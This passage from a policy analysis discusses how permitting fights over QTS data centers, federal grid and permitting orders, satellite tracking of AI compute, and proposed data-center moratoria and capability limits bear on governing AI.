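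The court kept a ban on construction in place while the losing side decided whether to appeal. The county and Compass gave up, and on July 2 QTS terminated its project and withdrew its filings. QTS said Digital Gateway would have brought tens of billions of dollars in investment, substantial annual tax revenue and thousands of long-term jobs (Bafna, 2026, *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia*).

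These figures are the developer's projections for buildings that do not exist, and they leave out what the neighbors stood to lose. The lost tax revenue is probably the most reliable projection, since data centers contain a lot of taxable equipment. The investment may be lost only to the county, as QTS said that Virginia remained a major part of its business and pointed to $5 billion of investment in the center of the state.

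### Whether federal law was the obstacle

The need for permission to build held back Digital Gateway. QTS's plan for Fayetteville became public only three months before Prince William County, Virginia, amended its land-use plan. Yet Fayetteville had two buildings running in the year a judge struck down Digital Gateway's rezonings.

The same federal environmental laws applied in both places, but local politics differed. Fayette County's development authority had helped recruit QTS, whereas Prince William's board was almost evenly split. Two sites cannot show what delays data centers in general, and few are proposed next to a Civil War battlefield, but the comparison suggests that federal law was not the main obstacle for QTS.

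The July 2025 order came too late to affect the 2023 vote, and an earlier order would not have saved the vote. With tens of billions of dollars of planned investment, Digital Gateway could easily have met the order's spending test, and it would have benefited from a faster federal wetlands permit if it had needed one. But federal exclusions and dashboards would not have supplied the documents missing from the county clerk's office.

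Whether a government can speed up approvals without weakening protection depends on the rule. Virginia has since dropped its requirement of a six-day gap between advertisements, and residents probably lose little by that (Williams Mullen, *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy*, 2026). By the time the board met, the state had already dropped the requirement of five days between the second advertisement and the hearing, but the county had not updated its own ordinance. The missing rezoning text matters more, because residents cannot judge a rezoning without reading it. Under Virginia's current timing rules, the advertisements of December 2 and 5 would probably have been early enough, but the county would still have had no text to show.

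The county also saved no time by voting without new advertisements, which would have taken a few weeks. It then spent more than two years defending the vote in court. The developers might have lost the project even if the county had postponed the vote, since the decision would probably have passed to the new board. The appeals court thought it unclear whether the rezonings would have passed at a later date. Its ruling did not forbid the county to advertise properly and vote again. The approval was overturned because of the faulty notice, but continued local opposition probably better explains why no new approval followed.

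### Where federal action can help

The federal measures are more likely to affect power supply. A data center with zoning approval still needs electricity, and new power plants can wait years for permission to connect to the grid. FERC has approved a fast track in PJM for up to ten large power projects a year, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM’s Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026).

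In November FERC also approved faster studies for MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, where about 125 gigawatts of proposed plants and storage faced delays (Howland (2026), in *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*). QTS is building its Cedar Rapids campus in that region. But many proposed plants never get built, and faster studies do not provide the turbines or workers needed to build them. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*, reported in June that the trade group Advanced Energy United saw significant progress in the operators' reforms but no evidence yet that requests were moving faster.

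The July 2025 order could help with the power plants themselves. Gas turbines like those Georgia Power is adding at Plant Wansley need air permits under federal law, even when a state agency issues the permits. Long power lines may need federal approval where they cross wetlands or federal land.

County zoning has much less force on federal land, so a company that leased part of a military base might avoid a vote like the one in Prince William, which faster permits alone would not let it do. It would still need a power connection, and its neighbors would still hear the generators. Leasing federal land would be a change for QTS, whose Fayetteville and Digital Gateway projects were both on private land.

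On private land, overriding a county's zoning would probably take an act of Congress. Congress has done something similar for interstate gas pipelines, which can go ahead over local objections once FERC approves them. The July 2025 order contains no such provision for data centers. FERC's 2026 orders and the grid operators' proposals concern grid connections, and none of them would let QTS build on land a county has reserved for farming.

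## Whether data-center construction can be used to govern AI

The lawsuit that stopped Digital Gateway was decided on advertising rules, but some researchers and politicians want governments to use their power over data centers to regulate AI itself. This approach is called compute governance. It uses control over, or knowledge of, AI chips and data centers to make and enforce rules on AI. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models.

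*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Sastry, Heim and colleagues in February 2024, gave the idea of governing AI through computing hardware its present form. Anyone with a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model can share a copy and keep the original, but chips are physical objects, so their owner can keep others from using them. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. It is also easy to measure how much computing a given number of chips can do. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a government can influence the whole supply by regulating a handful of firms.

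Buildings have only some of these advantages. A campus like Fayetteville is easy to detect, and its power connection roughly limits how much compute it can hold. But QTS cannot deny anyone access to chips it does not own, and many companies can build a data center.

Sastry and colleagues describe how governments could use compute to see who is developing what, influence who gets to build which systems and when, and enforce rules on developers. The 19 co-authors disagree about which specific measures would be wise.

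### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI's public database shows how much anyone can learn about data centers without a government's legal powers. When it opened in November 2025, it covered 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the AI compute delivered worldwide, according to Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It now covers 99 sites, and Epoch estimates its share at 46 percent, with a range of 30 to 79 percent.

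Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers search satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates roughly how much power they can draw. Epoch counts the cooling units, notes their type and their fans, and estimates their capacity with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 MW of cooling. The towers' water flow, as stated in a permit, implied almost exactly the same figure.

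Permits also include plans that satellite images cannot show. A data center normally needs an air permit because its diesel generators pollute, and the permit can list the generators and sometimes the number of buildings planned. To estimate compute from power, Epoch then has to judge which chips are inside, usually by working out what the owner was buying at the time.

Estimating a data center's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images can produce large errors. Epoch initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside to count. Epoch also does not explain in detail how it analyzes the images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth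 with Satellite Imagery*.

Epoch AI learned much more about the buildings at Cedar Rapids than about their tenant. Its *QTS Cedar Rapids* puts the first three buildings at 448 MW of IT power. Multiplying by 1.4 for cooling and other overhead gives about 627 MW, close to the 616 MW that a QTS shell company had requested. Epoch also used grid-operator data for this site, so the two figures may not be fully independent. In October 2026 the three buildings appeared finished, but the many cars and trucks parked beside them suggested that crews were still testing equipment, and Epoch did not count the buildings as running. It lists Meta as the chip owner and user but labels both entries "speculative". Another Epoch page names Meta without that label.

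Epoch knows even less about who uses two QTS sites in Sandston, near Richmond, Virginia. Epoch AI's *QTS Richmond 1* and *QTS Richmond 3* estimate their IT power at 238 MW and 144 MW. Details such as full parking lots and a colored blur on a cooling fan, which suggested that the fan was turning, led Epoch to judge that buildings were running. Together the sites have about 418,000 H100-equivalents, more than Fairwater Atlanta had when it briefly led the world. Epoch normally infers the type of chip from the owner, but it does not know who owns these chips, so its compute figures for Richmond are probably less reliable than its power figures.

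A government could fill this gap by requiring disclosure. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies and developers report large uses of compute, and that countries set up an international registry of AI chips. A registry could show who owns the chips at Richmond, but Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that it could also leak commercial and strategic secrets.

### What a landlord can know or stop

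*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes regulating AI through compute providers, the companies that make computing power available to developers. The proposal is modeled on banks, which check customers' identities, keep records and block illegal payments. Compute providers would likewise record who uses how much compute, verify some of what customers do with it, and cut off customers who break the rules. They would also protect models from theft.

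Because a provider runs the machines, it could probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much compute the job has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot currently tell what data the model is being trained on or whether the customer has run a particular safety test.

At Fayetteville the provider is Microsoft, and QTS, as its landlord, is one step further from the computing. QTS knows who its tenants are, which Epoch does not know for Richmond, and presumably how much electricity each building uses. Chips that train a model work in step, so swings in electricity demand might hint at a training run, but they would not show which model was being trained or for which of Microsoft's customers.

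QTS is also badly placed to enforce rules. A cloud provider can refuse one customer or stop one job, but QTS could only cut power to a building or a large part of it. That would stop everything else the tenant runs there and, unless a law required it, would presumably break the lease. QTS can do more about physical security, since as landlord it can control who enters the site.

Relying on providers also has a weakness, because Microsoft would be checking itself when it trains its own models at Fayetteville. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to a company's internal use, but a regulator would still need a way to verify the company's reports. Their main example was President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

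### Conditions on land and power

Governments can also influence who builds by attaching conditions to things that developers need. Biden tried this with land in an order of January 14, 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). He directed the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three federal sites, if possible, to lease for data centers that could train models near the state of the art. The centers were to be running by the end of 2027.

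Under the order's principles, AI companies would pay for the infrastructure they needed, and new clean power would match the demand from AI sites. Leases had to require enough new clean power to match a site's use hour by hour, according to PolicyRisk's summary. The order also called for high labor standards and better protection of AI laboratories against cyber and physical threats.

Trump's July 2025 order revoked these terms but continued to offer federal land. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) objects to Biden's "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements" but does not mention the security provisions. A developer with enough private land, like QTS at Fayetteville, could have avoided Biden's terms anyway by not building on federal land.

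Developers find it harder to do without a grid connection. In late 2025 the Institute for Progress, a research group that wants AI infrastructure built faster, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to use connections as leverage. It proposed mandatory security and reliability standards for large customers that get faster connection studies in return for agreeing to curtail their power use.

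The institute fears that an attacker could take over a site's controls and switch a gigawatt of demand on and off, or deliberately trigger the kind of mass disconnection that happened by accident in Virginia in July 2024. Its standards would cover owners as well as operators, so they would probably bind QTS. But they would protect data centers and the grid from attackers, without restricting which models a company could train.

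### The case for a moratorium

A construction ban works even when the tenant is unknown. Supporters can argue that better models need more compute, and that developers must build new data centers to get it. Large buildings are hard to hide and cannot open without permits and power. A government could slow AI down by halting construction until safety rules are in place.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would govern AI by halting data-center construction. The Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The Senate text, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, covers data centers of any size that develop or run AI at scale, as well as those above 20 MW that have liquid cooling or racks built for very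 high power. It applies to owners whether they have one tenant or many. Work already under way would have to stop, including work on the last four buildings at QTS's Cedar Rapids site.

Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, shared AI's economic gains with workers, and protected electricity customers, the environment and local communities. The laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. In the meantime, the Energy Department would report every quarter on each site's finances, water, power, noise and wages, and could inspect sites. The reports would not have to name each site's tenant, its chips or the models trained there, which is an odd omission for a bill meant to make AI safe.

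The bill has not become law. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The Associated Press had called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a report published by PBS as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

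New York went further in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide pause, which covers certain state environmental permits. Projects can continue if they need only local approval or if their state applications were already complete (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). The legislature had already passed a stricter bill by wide margins (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). That bill had yet to reach Hochul's desk on December 2 (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*, 2026).

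Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centers in April, saying it would hurt a part of the state that needed an economic boost (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). In Georgia, a bill to stop local governments from permitting data centers had been introduced but had not advanced by June, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*.

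| Measure | Size covered | Status | What would end the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill | Any size if used for AI at scale; otherwise above 20 MW with AI-type equipment | Introduced | Laws on AI safety, workers, electricity bills and the environment |
| New York order | 50 MW or more | In force since July 14, 2026 | An environmental review, expected to take about a year |
| New York bill | 20 MW threshold | Passed June 4, unsigned in early December | One year passing |
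| Maine bill | Above 20 MW | Vetoed April 24 | November 2027 |
| Georgia bill | Any size | Introduced, as of June 8 | December 2028 |

Voters have been less hesitant than governors to limit data centers. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose to limit development in 40 of them (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In Washington State, Governor Bob Ferguson backed tighter regulation in December, while environmental justice advocates kept pushing for a moratorium (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

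The state pauses give governments little leverage over AI because they would end regardless of what AI companies do. New York's order will lapse when officials finish studying the grid, water, air and host communities, and the other state measures would end on a set date.

### Four objections

A moratorium may just move construction elsewhere. QTS pointed to its other investments in Virginia after it gave up Digital Gateway, and a developer blocked in New York can try to build in Ohio. Under a federal ban, developers could build only abroad. The Institute for Progress warns that even slow grid connections could push American companies overseas, where the US government has less oversight and AI technology would be easier to steal.

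The federal bill would ban exports of chips and servers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. This could work because so few companies make advanced chips, although Sastry and colleagues warn that such controls encourage evasion and rival supply chains. The ban would start immediately, when even the United States would not yet have such laws, so it would probably cut off nearly every country, including allies.

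A pause on construction would also leave existing data centers running, including Epoch's 99 sites, which have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Supporters can reply that they want to stop growth, and the federal bill bans upgrades as well as new buildings. The ban on upgrades matters a good deal because newer chips provide more compute per megawatt. Epoch's projections imply that the second phase at Cedar Rapids will hold about 2,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,000 at Richmond 1. If QTS's tenant could fit the newer chips into Richmond 1, the site's compute would rise from 243,000 to about 600,000 H100-equivalents without a new building or more power.

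Inspectors would have to enter data centers to enforce that ban, because satellite images cannot show a change of chips. New York's order probably would not prevent such a swap unless the swap required a new environmental permit. A freeze would also favor companies that already have large sites, and their landlords. With fewer new buildings to move to, QTS's tenants would have more reason to renew their leases.

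A developer could also get around a moratorium by training one model across several smaller sites. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large training runs needed chips in one place, but Microsoft has since linked data centers in Atlanta and Wisconsin. This weakens any rule based on the size of a site. To match the estimated peak demand of Fairwater Atlanta, a developer would need 16 to 19 sites of 49 MW, each just under New York's threshold. That would be slow and expensive, but possible. The federal bill would be harder to evade because it covers sites of any size that are used for AI at scale. Under a full freeze, a developer could only pool the compute it already had.

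Efficiency gains are a harder objection to answer. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years. The same buildings could then do far more, and more of the AI work that matters would fall below a threshold set in megawatts.

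Supporters of a moratorium can partly answer this by noting that Epoch's figure is for matching a score AI has already reached, not for training a better model than any that exists. Some of the savings presumably come from newer chips, which a ban on upgrades would keep out. Developers have also kept building larger sites as costs fell, which suggests that they still find extra compute valuable and would be slowed by losing it. But the delay would shrink as methods improved, so a moratorium could at best provide time to write rules for AI.

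### Limiting capability instead of construction

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They would apply however little compute a model had needed, so a company could not avoid them through efficiency gains.

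The limits would need a reliable measure of ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a lower number means better predictions.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's figures and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Relying on it would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. This can make a model better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting text. Megawatts are a much cruder measure of AI, but a company cannot change them by switching training methods.

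Companies could also abandon a voluntary agreement. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The evaluators could examine the models, which neither Epoch, with its satellite images, nor QTS can do.

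Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If the computing power of the largest data center keeps doubling every seven months, it will be about six times as great by then. The draft's capability limits could restrict what QTS's tenant trains at Cedar Rapids, but they would not stop QTS from finishing the site.
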